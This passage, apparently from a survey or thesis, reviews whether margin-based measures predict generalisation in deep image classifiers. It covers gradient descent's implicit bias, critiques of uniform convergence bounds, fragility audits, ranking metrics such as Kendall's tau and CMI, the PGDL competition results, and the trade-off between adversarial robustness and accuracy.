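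The bound would be of little use if training did not produce large margins, and Bartlett and colleagues left open whether it does. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) answered this for two-class linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They assumed that some linear classifier classifies every training sample correctly and that training minimises a loss with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss.

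Such a loss is never exactly zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the weights after it has fitted every sample. With the loss $e^{-q}$ for a sample with output margin $q$, each sample pulls on the weights in proportion to $e^{-q}$. A sample with a margin of 2 pulls about 20 times as hard as one with a margin of 5, for inputs of equal length. Once the weights have doubled, the margins are 4 and 10 and the ratio is about 400. Eventually, almost all of the pull comes from the samples nearest the boundary, and the boundary turns to give them more room. After $t$ steps the weights are

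$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}} \log t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ points in the direction that maximises the smallest margin, as in a support vector machine, and $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ grows so much more slowly that it ceases to matter.

The margin improves very slowly, with its shortfall from the best possible value shrinking like $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps. Halving that shortfall can mean going from a thousand steps to a million. The loss shrinks much faster, like $1/t$. This difference could explain why long training still helps when the loss is already tiny. The result is specific to gradient descent, and adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, can favour other solutions.

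Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to many deep networks. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no added constants, multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. They therefore divide the smallest output margin by the length of the full weight vector $\theta$ raised to the power $L$:

$$\bar{\gamma}(\theta) = \frac{\min_n q_n(\theta)}{\lVert \theta \rVert_2^L}$$

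Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training sample is classified correctly, a smoothed version of this quantity never decreases, and the gap between the two tends to zero. The weights approach directions that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but these directions may not give the largest possible margin. For ReLU networks, the proof covers only training with infinitely small steps.

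Lyu and Li checked the prediction with convolutional networks on MNIST. With a constant learning rate, the normalised margin had reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data and was still rising. When they increased the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012. The distances from both training and test images to the boundary also grew noticeably.

These theorems are about the smallest margin, so they do not imply that the average margin rises. They also hold for any labels the network can fit, including random ones, so a margin that grows during training is not evidence that the network will generalise.

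### Bounds that are too large and grow with more data

A bound above 1 guarantees nothing, because no error rate can exceed 1. Margin bounds for deep networks are usually far above 1. If 20 layers each have a spectral norm of 2, the product of the norms is about a million. With inputs of length 1 and 50,000 training samples, the main term of the bound is then at least $4{,}700/\gamma$ before the correction factor. Bounds this large might still rank networks correctly by test error, but they cannot guarantee that the error is low.

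A more damaging objection is that the bounds can grow with the size of the training set even as test error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on different amounts of MNIST data. They stopped training each network when 99 per cent of its samples had an output margin of at least 10, so they could use the same threshold in every bound. The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, while the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, 16 times as much data would cut the error to less than a third and increase the bounds more than sixfold.

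The bounds rose because the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to the number of samples, which outweighed the $\sqrt{n}$ in the denominator. The networks in this experiment updated their weights after every sample, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the growth is not universal. But a bound that can rise while generalisation improves is a poor explanation of why networks generalise.

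### An example in which the method of proof fails

Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence, the technique behind these bounds. A uniform convergence bound limits the difference between training error and true error for every classifier in a class at once, on all but a small fraction of possible training sets. They show that this requirement can be impossible to meet even when every classifier in the class generalises well.

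Their simplest example is a linear classifier with two classes, $+1$ and $-1$. A few of the input values indicate the class, and a much larger number are noise. After one step of gradient descent, the classifier has the right weights on the useful values, but its other weights have absorbed the noise from its training samples. The useful values contribute 4 to the output margin of every sample, and a training sample's own noise contributes about 32 more. New samples have unrelated noise, which contributes almost nothing, so their margins are about 4 and the classifier labels nearly all of them correctly.

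Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set leaves the useful part's contribution at 4 but changes the noise's contribution to about $-32$, so the classifier gets every sample wrong. The reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original. Every training set has such a counterpart, and a uniform convergence bound can exclude only a small fraction of datasets, which must be the same for all classifiers. The bound must therefore allow for an error close to 100 per cent, although the true error is close to zero. Restricting the class to classifiers that training produces does not help.

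A wide ReLU network behaved the same way in an experiment by Nagarajan and Kolter. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and test error fell as the training set grew. They then moved each training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network misclassified every moved point, for training sets of up to 60,000 points. Near each training point, the boundary bent far enough to put the nearest point of the other sphere on the wrong side, but near random test points it very probably ran between the spheres.

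This affects margins as well as proofs. In both examples, training samples lie farther from a change of label than new samples do, so the average margin over the training set overstates the margin on new samples. Margins can still rank networks if the overstatement is similar for all of them.

The argument applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training and true error in both directions. Existing techniques produce bounds of this kind. Such bounds might still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, which the argument does not rule out. It is a conjecture that ordinary deep networks have similar small irregularities in their decision boundaries. Even if the bounds fail, margins and test error may still be related.

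### The fragility audit

If theory cannot guarantee that margin-based measures work, the case for them rests on how they behave in practice. Zhang and Louis tested many such measures in an October 2025 audit, revised in 2026. Earlier large comparisons often checked only whether a measure and the test error moved in the same direction. Zhang and Louis instead looked for fragility, meaning a large change in a measure after a small change in training that barely affects test error. They kept the data and network design fixed, altered one setting such as the optimiser or learning rate, and tracked the measures as the training set grew, as training continued and as the data became harder.

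Their main example is the path norm, which many researchers consider the strongest weight-based measure. To compute it, one squares every weight, feeds the network an input of all ones, sums the logits, divides by $n$ and takes the square root. A variant also divides by a low percentile of the training margins, such as the tenth.

For ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, the path norm began near 100,000 under stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and fell steadily as the training set grew. Under Adam at the same learning rate, 0.01, it was closer to 0.1 and moved up and down. When Adam's learning rate was lowered to 0.001, the path norm began above 100,000 and fell by four orders of magnitude. Test error hardly differed across the three settings. Dividing by the margin lowered the SGD curve about tenfold but did not remove the reversals.

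Label corruption gave contradictory trends too. As the researchers corrupted more training labels, the path norm fell with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001 but rose at 0.1. A smaller path norm could therefore indicate either more or less label corruption, depending on the learning rate.

The appendices contain results for measures based on the margin alone. The inverse margin, which should be small for a network that generalises well, fell smoothly with more CIFAR-10 data when Adam used a learning rate of 0.001, but stopped falling partway when the learning rate was 0.01. On FashionMNIST, it rose temporarily under Adam but fell steadily under SGD. During training, it dropped quickly under both optimisers and then stayed near its lowest value, while several measures of weight size kept growing under Adam.

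Zhang and Louis also calculated how much each measure differs between two runs whose test errors are within one percentage point of each other. They trained three network designs on two datasets with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. The table converts their logarithmic scores into the factor by which each measure typically differs between the two runs.

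| Measure | Typical factor between runs |
|---|---|
| Parameter count | 1 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| Path norm divided by margin | 2.6 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Product of spectral norms divided by margin | about $10^{28}$ |
| Product of spectral norms | about $10^{28}$ |

The margin is much more stable than the weight norms, and dividing a norm by the margin barely changes how unstable the norm is. This counts against the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, which depends mainly on the product of spectral norms. Part of the instability probably comes from normalisation layers, which Bartlett and colleagues removed from their networks. These layers rescale activations, so the weights before them can grow without changing the logits. The norm then rises while the output margin stays the same, so dividing the norm by the margin cannot cancel the growth.

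Stability alone is a weak reason to prefer a measure, as Zhang and Louis acknowledge. The parameter count, for example, is perfectly stable but predicts little. Their audit leaves out average input margins and normalised hidden margins, so it does not show whether those are fragile. Some sensitivity to the optimiser is desirable, because the optimiser can change which classifier training finds, but Zhang and Louis object to measures that change when the test error does not.

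### A measure based on functions

Zhang and Louis contrast these measures with a bound that Louis and Guillermo Valle-Pérez proposed in 2020, which ignores the trained weights altogether. It depends on the probability $P$ that a network of the given design, with random weights, would happen to fit the whole training set. For two classes, the error $\varepsilon$ of a classifier drawn at random from those that fit the data satisfies

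$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) < \frac{\ln(1/P) + \ln n + \ln(1/\delta) + \ln(1/\delta')}{n-1}$$

where $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are the allowed chances of failure for the draw of the training set and of the classifier. If $n = 10{,}000$, both chances are 0.01 and $P = e^{-1500}$, the error is below about 14 per cent. If $P = 2^{-10000}$, the chance of getting every label right by tossing coins, the limit is about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

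In one test on MNIST, a fully connected network had a test error of about 3 per cent and the bound was 14 per cent. Shuffling the pixels of the training and test images independently raised the error to nearly 50 per cent and the bound to 53 per cent. For ResNet-50 trained with SGD, the path norm fell from about 2,980 to 117 after the same shuffling, although the network could no longer generalise.

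The stability of this bound is also a limitation, because two networks with the same design and training data get the same value, whatever their optimiser, learning rate or training time. The bound therefore cannot help choose between them, which is one of the main uses of a margin measure. Zhang and Louis estimate $P$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes certain infinitely wide networks. This leaves out feature learning, in which real networks adapt their internal representations to the data, and it may be a poor approximation for networks trained with heavy data augmentation. The guarantee also applies to the randomly drawn classifier, which may differ from the network in use.

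### No guarantee under distribution shift

Both this bound and the margin bound assume that the training samples and the new samples come independently from the same distribution. For a network trained on photographs, the left side of the inequality is the error on further photographs from the same source. The bound could be close to zero while the network misclassified every pencil drawing. It also does not apply to blurred images unless the training distribution contains equally blurred images in the same proportion.

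The assumption also affects what the bound means when some training labels are wrong. If the process that produces the data mislabels a tenth of all samples, the bound limits how often the network disagrees with new labels from the same process. The network's error against correct labels can be higher or lower than that rate.

An image's margin may still help predict whether a small disturbance will change the network's label. When Bartlett and colleagues added random noise to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the smallest margins, the label changed in 5.86 per cent of cases, compared with 0.04 per cent for images with large margins. This result compares images within a single network, and the theorem does not establish a similar relationship between networks on noisy test data.

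## Whether average margins rank trained networks correctly

Zhang and Louis found the margin to be stable, but a stable measure can still rank networks in the wrong order. Researchers check the order by training a large collection of networks, measuring each one's margins and generalisation gap, and comparing the two rankings. In several such comparisons since 2018, hidden margins have usually done better than guessing and input margins often have not, but both can fail on a particular collection of networks.

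### Kendall's correlation on four networks

The usual score for a ranking is Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$. To compute it, one takes every pair of networks and checks whether the one with the larger average margin also has the higher test accuracy:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The result is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a perfectly reversed one, and about 0 if the margins are unrelated to accuracy. The following four invented networks all fit their training data perfectly. Two of them use dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage overfitting.

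| Network | Layers | Dropout | Average margin | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | no | 1.2 | 70 |
| B | 4 | yes | 1.0 | 74 |
| C | 8 | no | 2.2 | 80 |
| D | 8 | yes | 2.0 | 84 |

Four networks make six pairs. The margins put two pairs in the wrong order (A and B, C and D) and the other four in the right order, so $\tau = (4-2)/6 = 0.33$. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$, which is two-thirds here.

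### A separate score for each hyperparameter

This correlation hides a consistent mistake. The margin is right whenever the depth differs and wrong whenever only dropout differs. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, therefore introduced a granulated version of Kendall's correlation. They form small groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, which is a setting chosen before training, such as the depth or the learning rate. The score $\psi_i$ for hyperparameter $i$ is the average of $\tau$ over all the groups in which only $i$ varies, and the overall score is the average over the $n$ hyperparameters:

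$$\Psi = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi_i$$

In the example, A and C differ only in depth, as do B and D. The margin ranks both of these pairs correctly, so $\psi_{\text{depth}} = 1$. It ranks both pairs that differ only in dropout incorrectly, so $\psi_{\text{dropout}} = -1$ and $\Psi = 0$.

In a similar example for their own networks, Jiang and colleagues report that a measure that tracked depth perfectly and was otherwise random would reach a respectable $\tau$ of 0.362 but a $\Psi$ of only 0.11.

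### Sign error and conditional mutual information

Sign error counts the mistakes directly. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, write it for two networks $i$ and $j$ as

$$\ell_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\,1 - \operatorname{sgn}\big((g_i - g_j)(\mu_i - \mu_j)\big)\Big]$$

where $g$ is the gap and $\mu$ is a measure that should be small when the gap is small, such as the negative of the average margin. The error is 0 for a pair in the right order, 1 for a pair in the wrong order and ½ for a tie. Its average over the six pairs in the example is one-third. The average sign error contains the same information as $\tau$, but researchers can also look at the worst error instead of the average.

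Conditional mutual information (CMI) addresses a different problem. A wider network might have larger margins and also generalise better, without either of these causing the other. To remove such effects, Jiang and colleagues fix some of the hyperparameters and ask how much the order of the margins still reveals about the order of the gaps. The version most often used for margins fixes two hyperparameters at a time:

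$$\text{CMI} = 100 \times \min_{S} \frac{I(V_\mu; V_g \mid S)}{H(V_g \mid S)}$$

$S$ is a choice of two hyperparameters. For each pair of networks that share the same values of both, $V_g$ indicates which has the larger generalisation gap and $V_\mu$ indicates which has the larger value of the measure. $H$ is the uncertainty about $V_g$, and $I$ is the amount by which knowing $V_\mu$ reduces it. The score is the lowest value of $I/H$ over all choices of $S$.

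CMI values look low even for useful measures. A measure that orders two-thirds of the pairs correctly in every group has a CMI of about 8, and a CMI of 50 requires ordering about 89 per cent correctly. CMI also ignores direction, so a measure that orders every pair wrongly scores the same as one that orders every pair correctly. A high CMI is only weak evidence of a causal link, because the other hyperparameters still vary within each group. They cannot all be fixed, because that would leave no differences to explain.

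### Predicting the gap with a regression

In 2018, Jiang and colleagues tried to predict the size of the generalisation gap, which is harder than ranking networks. They used 756 networks, which they released as DEMOGEN. Of these, 216 were nine-layer convolutional networks and 216 were 32-layer residual networks, all trained on CIFAR-10. The other 324 were residual networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

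For each network, the researchers measured normalised margins at the input and three hidden layers. They summarised the margins at each layer with five statistics, took the logarithms of these 20 numbers, and fitted a linear regression to predict the generalisation gap from them. They tested the regression on networks left out of the fit. The score $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always predicting the average gap, and negative for worse ones.

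| Predictor | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 statistics | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| All 20, without normalisation | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| All 20, without logarithms | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Five statistics from the best layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Output margins divided by spectral complexity | 0.70 | not tested | not tested |
| Gradient-based estimate of the input margin | below 0 | below 0 | below 0 |

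These predictions are impressive, but they do not show that networks with larger average margins generalise better, because the regression fits a separate coefficient for each statistic and some of those coefficients may be negative. Fitting it also requires similar networks whose generalisation gaps are already known.

The networks also differed in how well they fitted their training data. To obtain small gaps, the researchers regularised some networks so strongly that training accuracy fell. The gaps on CIFAR-100 ranged from 1 to 75 points, and no network had a test accuracy above 73 per cent. A network with a gap of 1 point therefore had a training accuracy of at most 74 per cent. The regression may have predicted the gaps partly by detecting poor fit, which training accuracy already measures.

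### Output margins in 2,187 networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures*, Jiang and colleagues removed most of this variation by training every network until its training loss reached 0.01. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven hyperparameters with three values each. Including repeated runs and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks, which they used to test over 40 measures. Their margin measure was the inverse of the tenth-percentile output margin on the training set, not of the mean margin.

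| Measure | $\tau$ | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best sharpness measure | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Remaining training loss | 0.149 | 0.147 |
| Output margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| True gap plus random error | 0.714 | 0.487 |

Sharpness describes how little the weights have to change before the training error rises. The last row is a benchmark measure, made by adding random errors of about two percentage points to the true gaps. Even this measure had a $\Psi$ below 0.5, because many of the networks that differ in one hyperparameter have almost the same gap, so no measure could realistically come close to 1.

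The output margin ordered only about 56 per cent of all pairs correctly. It did slightly worse than the final training loss, which the researchers had tried to make equal for all the networks. Its accuracy depended heavily on which setting was changed. The margin scored 0.758 for changes in depth, or about 88 per cent of pairs in the right order, but −0.593 for changes in dropout, or about 20 per cent. It also failed for weight decay, with a score of −0.211. More dropout usually reduces the generalisation gap, so a researcher who relied on the margin would often have chosen too little dropout.

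The spectral bound, similar to the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, did far worse than guessing. Networks with a lower bound tended to generalise worse, for each of the seven hyperparameters. This controlled test confirms that dividing margins by a product of weight norms does not rank networks reliably. The experiment did not include the normalised hidden margins that had done so well in the regressions.

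### Worst cases instead of averages

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to averaging over experiments at all. They argue that a measure represents a theory of why networks generalise, and that "a satisfying theory cannot simply predict well on average". They therefore compute the average sign error separately for each environment, by which they mean one specific kind of change to an experiment, and judge a measure by the highest of these errors:

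$$\text{robust error} = \max_{e}\; \operatorname{average}_{(i,j) \in e}\; \ell_{ij}$$

In the example with four networks, the average error over all pairs is one-third, but the robust error is 1 because the measure misranks every pair that differs only in dropout.

They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments with CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They varied network width, depth, learning rate and the number of training samples. Every measure got the order completely wrong under at least one change, so none beat a coin toss on robust (worst-case) error. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, but none reliably predicted the effect of changes in width and depth.

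This test is very strict. With enough environments, a generally good measure may well fail completely in one of them, especially if the networks there have nearly equal gaps. Nakai and colleagues reduce this problem by giving less weight to pairs with similar gaps and by dropping environments with too few informative pairs. The right standard also depends on the purpose. Someone choosing among networks that differ in many ways may accept a measure that is usually right, but a measure that fails whenever the width changes cannot explain why wide networks generalise.

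Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a measure can be useful without holding under every possible change. Their example is a support vector machine, where one bound on the error depends on the length of the weight vector. As with the mango classifier, rescaling the weights changes no labels, so the length does not cause the error. But training makes the length depend on the data, so the bound is informative as long as nobody changes the weights afterwards. Margins could be useful in the same limited way.

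### The PGDL competition

The most thorough test of hidden and input margins uses networks from Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL), a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2020. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) invited researchers to propose measures that predict generalisation. The competition used 550 convolutional networks in eight groups, or tasks. Every network had a training accuracy of at least 99 per cent, so a measure could not succeed by detecting which networks fit their training data poorly.

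*Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020), one team's account, explains that entrants' access varied by task. They could see the test error of every network in Tasks 1 and 2, but only their own scores on Tasks 4 and 5. (There is no Task 3.) The organisers withheld Tasks 6 to 9, allowed a few submissions, and revealed the scores after the competition ended.

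Mouton lists the average CMI of several methods on the development tasks and the held-out tasks:

| Method | Where it measures the margin | Tasks 1–5 | Tasks 6–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup margin summary | hidden layers | 31.56 | 13.93 |
| Augment margin summary | hidden layers | 30.09 | 9.29 |
| kV-GN-Margin | first hidden layer | 27.29 | 7.55 |
| kV-Margin | output | 21.51 | 6.48 |
| Winning entry | no margin | 19.94 | 22.92 |

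Natekar and Sharma, the winning team, also devised the two "summary" methods. Both average normalised hidden margins over the layers. The Mixup version measures them at blends of the activations of two training samples, and the other measures them for altered training images. Such samples are meant to resemble unseen data more closely than the training set does. In the kV methods, Chuang and colleagues divide the output or hidden margins by k-variance. The winning entry combines a score for how well the hidden activations cluster by class with the network's accuracy on blends of training images from the same class.

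### Why the margin scores fell

All four margin methods lost more than half of their score on the held-out tasks. One reason is overfitting to the development tasks, where entrants could try many ideas and keep whatever scored best. The organisers later observed that measures based on altered images were especially prone to overfitting, because an alteration that suits one dataset may not suit another.

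Tuning cannot fully explain the drop, though. The simplest method uses the mean normalised margin at the first hidden layer, which leaves little to tune except the choice of layer. In Mouton's results, its average CMI still falls from 25.0 on the development tasks to 8.3 on the held-out ones. For the mean over all hidden layers, it falls from 16.3 to 3.0. Chuang and colleagues also designed their methods after the organisers had released every task, and their scores show the same drop.

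The held-out tasks must therefore be harder for margins. The winning entry scored slightly better on them, so they are not harder for every measure. (Mouton writes that this entry lost 41 per cent of its score, but a table in the same thesis contradicts this.) In two of these tasks, the networks are hard to rank because their test accuracies are so close, varying by only 7 points in Task 7 (pictures of pets) and about 3 points in Task 8 (FashionMNIST). But in Task 6 (pictures of flowers), accuracy varies by more than 15 points, and the first-layer margin still has a CMI of only 4.2. In Task 4, accuracy varies by 14 points and the same margin has a CMI of 35.1.

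Methods that aim only at prediction can outperform margins. Yi Zhang and colleagues trained generators to produce artificial test images and measured each network's accuracy on them. This gave a CMI of 50.93 on the development tasks, far higher than any margin method scored. The flower and pet datasets, however, were too small to train adequate generators. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel also object in *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) that such a method does not connect generalisation with any property of the network.

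### Input margins against hidden margins

Mouton measured the Taylor margins of all 550 networks and correlated each network's mean margin with its test accuracy. The hidden margins are normalised by total variance, and the last column shows their average over all convolutional layers.

| Task and training data | Test accuracy (%) | Input | First hidden | Last hidden | All hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
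| 1: CIFAR-10 | 66.8–86.3 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 2: SVHN | 70.3–95.1 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 4: CINIC-10 | 53.9–67.9 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 5: CINIC-10 | 25.3–66.7 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 6: Oxford flowers | 58.4–73.9 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 7: Oxford pets | 44.8–51.8 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 8: FashionMNIST | 90.4–93.6 | −0.12 | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
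| 9: CIFAR-10, augmented | 84.4–93.1 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Average $\tau$ | | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

On average, margins at the first hidden layer put about 75 per cent of pairs of networks in the right order, and input margins about 62 per cent. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, input margins are useless for ranking networks. On flowers and FashionMNIST, networks with larger input margins tend to be slightly less accurate.

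The choice of hidden layer matters a lot. The last layer is the best choice for Task 1 but nearly useless for Tasks 4 and 5, where the first layer works well. Someone with a new collection of networks and no test data cannot know which layer to use. The first layer has the best average, 0.51, but Mouton could identify it only from the results for all the tasks, so that figure is probably a little optimistic for new networks.

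In Task 2, input margins and first-layer margins have almost the same $\tau$, 0.68 and 0.70, but their CMI is 6.1 and 37.1, so one correlation is not enough to compare them. In the granulated scores, input margins predict the effects of depth (1.00) and dropout (0.93) almost perfectly but are close to guessing for weight decay (0.11) and batch size (−0.15), the number of samples the network processes before each weight update. First-layer margins score at least 0.59 on all four.

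Mouton also repeated the 2018 study's regression within each task, fitting it on two-thirds of the networks and predicting the generalisation gaps of the rest. In Task 9, the regression fitted 20 coefficients to 21 networks, and the average $R^2$ was about −2,215. With only two statistics per layer, hidden margins reached an $R^2$ between 0.63 and 0.93 on six tasks, but 0.38 for pets and 0.30 for FashionMNIST. Input margins reached 0.86 on Task 2, 0.79 on Task 4 and at most 0.51 on the other tasks.

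These regressions used hidden margins from three evenly spaced layers. An unweighted average of the same margins ranks the networks much worse, with a mean $\tau$ of 0.37. The layers evidently contain useful information that only a suitable weighting can extract. Finding that weighting requires networks whose test accuracy is already known.

### Which hyperparameters cause the failures

The next table gives Mouton's granulated scores for the six most common hyperparameters. Each cell contains the average over the tasks in which that hyperparameter varied, then the lowest and highest single-task scores.

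| Hyperparameter | Input margin | First hidden margin |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | −0.03 (−0.63 to 0.58) | 0.60 (0.19 to 0.83) |
| Batch size | −0.12 (−0.88 to 0.44) | 0.46 (−0.06 to 0.83) |
| Weight decay | 0.21 (−0.08 to 0.75) | 0.53 (0.00 to 1.00) |
| Dropout | 0.14 (−0.50 to 0.93) | 0.24 (−0.53 to 0.96) |
| Depth | 0.38 (−0.31 to 1.00) | 0.46 (−0.50 to 0.96) |
| Width | 0.44 (−0.06 to 0.92) | 0.29 (−0.08 to 0.83) |

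On average, input margins fail to rank networks correctly when the networks differ in learning rate or batch size, which affect training but not architecture. They do better when the networks differ in depth or width, and for width they beat hidden margins. Hidden margins do worst when the networks differ in dropout, as the output margin did in *Fantastic Generalization Measures*.

However, the averages are a poor guide to any single task. First-layer margins predict the effect of weight decay perfectly for flowers but not at all for FashionMNIST. They predict the effect of depth almost perfectly in Task 1 but tend to predict the opposite of its effect in Task 8, although the networks in both tasks have similar designs. Mouton concludes that how well margins predict generalisation depends more on the combination of dataset and network family than on any one hyperparameter. Keeping a single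 hyperparameter such as dropout constant would therefore not make margins reliable.

### Whether more exact distances help

The Taylor estimate is often inaccurate, so measurement error might explain the poor rankings. To test this, Mouton measured the networks again with the modified DeepFool, once with full steps and once with the more accurate quarter steps.

| Method | Input: $\tau$ | Input: CMI | First hidden: $\tau$ | First hidden: CMI |
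|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor estimate | 0.24 | 4.1 | 0.51 | 16.8 |
| DeepFool, full steps | 0.26 | 5.0 | 0.53 | 16.7 |
| DeepFool, quarter steps | 0.19 | 5.7 | 0.52 | 16.1 |

The largest improvement in $\tau$ over the Taylor estimate on any task was 0.10. In Task 1, the most exact input margins made the ranking worse, changing the correlation from 0.03 to −0.16. The true distance to the boundary is evidently a poor predictor, so a better search algorithm would not fix input margins. One remedy Mouton proposes is to measure the distance only along the directions in which the training data vary most.

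### How far the evidence reaches

These margin results come from convolutional networks that classify small images. Mouton tested only networks with 2 to 12 layers because larger ones would have required too much computation, and the deepest networks in DEMOGEN have 32 layers. A more recent audit by Zhang and Louis covers the inverse output margin in DenseNet-121, which has 121 layers. The 2026 benchmark by Nakai and colleagues also covers this measure, in three convolutional designs trained on CIFAR-10, the deepest of them a 32-layer residual network. None of these results shows whether average margins can rank transformers, the design behind current language models.

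Adversarial attacks provide some indirect evidence for larger image classifiers. They look for the smallest change to an input that fools a network, which approximates its input margin. Mouton cites two comparisons of networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Su and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool, but Rozsa and colleagues found the opposite in a comparison of eight.

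## Why raw input margins mislead, and margins along the directions in which data vary

If larger input margins made a network generalise better, training it to have larger margins should raise its test accuracy. Elsayed and colleagues tried this with a loss function that penalises a network for every training sample too close to the boundary. For a sample $x$ with label $y$ and a rival class $j$, the penalty is

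$$\max\left\{0,\; \gamma - \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\lVert \nabla f_y(x) - \nabla f_j(x) \rVert_2}\right\}$$

The fraction is the Taylor estimate of the margin, which is negative for a misclassified sample, and $\gamma$ is the target margin. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, a correctly classified sample with a margin of 0.4 adds 0.1 to the loss, and a misclassified sample 0.2 from the boundary adds 0.7. The penalty can also apply to hidden layers, with the activations in place of the input.

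On CIFAR-10, Elsayed and colleagues applied the penalty at five layers, including the input. This raised the average estimated distance from test images to the boundary from about 70 with ordinary training to about 100, but test accuracy was around 90 per cent with both. The two kinds of training also gave the same accuracy on MNIST (99.4 per cent) and ImageNet (78 per cent).

The penalty did help under harder conditions. With 68 training images from MNIST, the best margin network was about 3.7 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one. With 80 per cent of the MNIST labels flipped at random, the best margin network scored 96.4 per cent and the ordinary one 93.9. On ImageNet pictures altered by a simple attack, the penalty raised accuracy from 33 to 44 per cent. But networks with the penalty only at the input did worse on all these kinds of task than networks with it at every layer,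 so input margins alone can't explain the benefit.

### Adversarial training and the cost of robustness

Adversarial training also enlarges input margins. At each step, it searches for the small change to a training sample that most increases the network's loss, then updates the weights using the altered sample. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained networks this way on different amounts of data. With few training images, adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered test images, especially on MNIST. The advantage shrank with more images, and on the full datasets the adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinarily trained ones.

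They argue that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, and prove it for an artificial dataset. Each sample has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Its first input value equals $y$ with 95 per cent probability and $-y$ otherwise. The other values are each weakly correlated with the label, and are drawn from a normal distribution with a small mean, $\eta y$, and a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose there are 900 hints and $\eta = 0.1$. A single hint is almost useless, but their average has a mean of $0.1y$ and a standard deviation of $1/30$. The sign of the average therefore gives the right label 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who may change every value by 0.2 can shift that mean to $-0.1y$, which cuts the accuracy to 0.1 per cent. A classifier that uses only the first value scores 95 per cent with or without the attack, because a change of 0.2 cannot reverse the sign of 1 or $-1$.

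Tsipras and colleagues prove that this trade-off applies to every classifier. If a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its accuracy under attack is at most $19\delta$. A classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy can therefore reach at most 19 per cent under attack, even with unlimited training data.

However, the result depends on how one measures the size of a change. An attack that changes 900 values by 0.2 each has a Euclidean length of 6. In Euclidean distance, the classifier that averages the hints has a mean margin of 3 and the one that uses the first value has a margin of 1, so the more accurate classifier has the larger margin. The theorem therefore does not show that accurate networks must have small Euclidean margins. The experiments are better evidence for that, since the loss of accuracy on images also appeared when the researchers limited the Euclidean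 length of the changes.

### Conflicting evidence about the trade-off

The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) reports that multiple studies have found a significant trade-off between robustness and accuracy. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes this trade-off to shortcuts, patterns that predict the label in the training data but may fail to when conditions change. That argument concerns robustness to new conditions, which a large distance to the decision boundary does not guarantee.

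Mouton also cites an opposing view from Stutz and colleagues, who distinguish two kinds of adversarial example. Most lie outside the region of input space that real images of the class occupy (often called the data manifold). The rest lie within it, and Stutz and colleagues regard these as ordinary generalisation errors. On this view, removing these errors should improve accuracy, so robustness and accuracy need not conflict.

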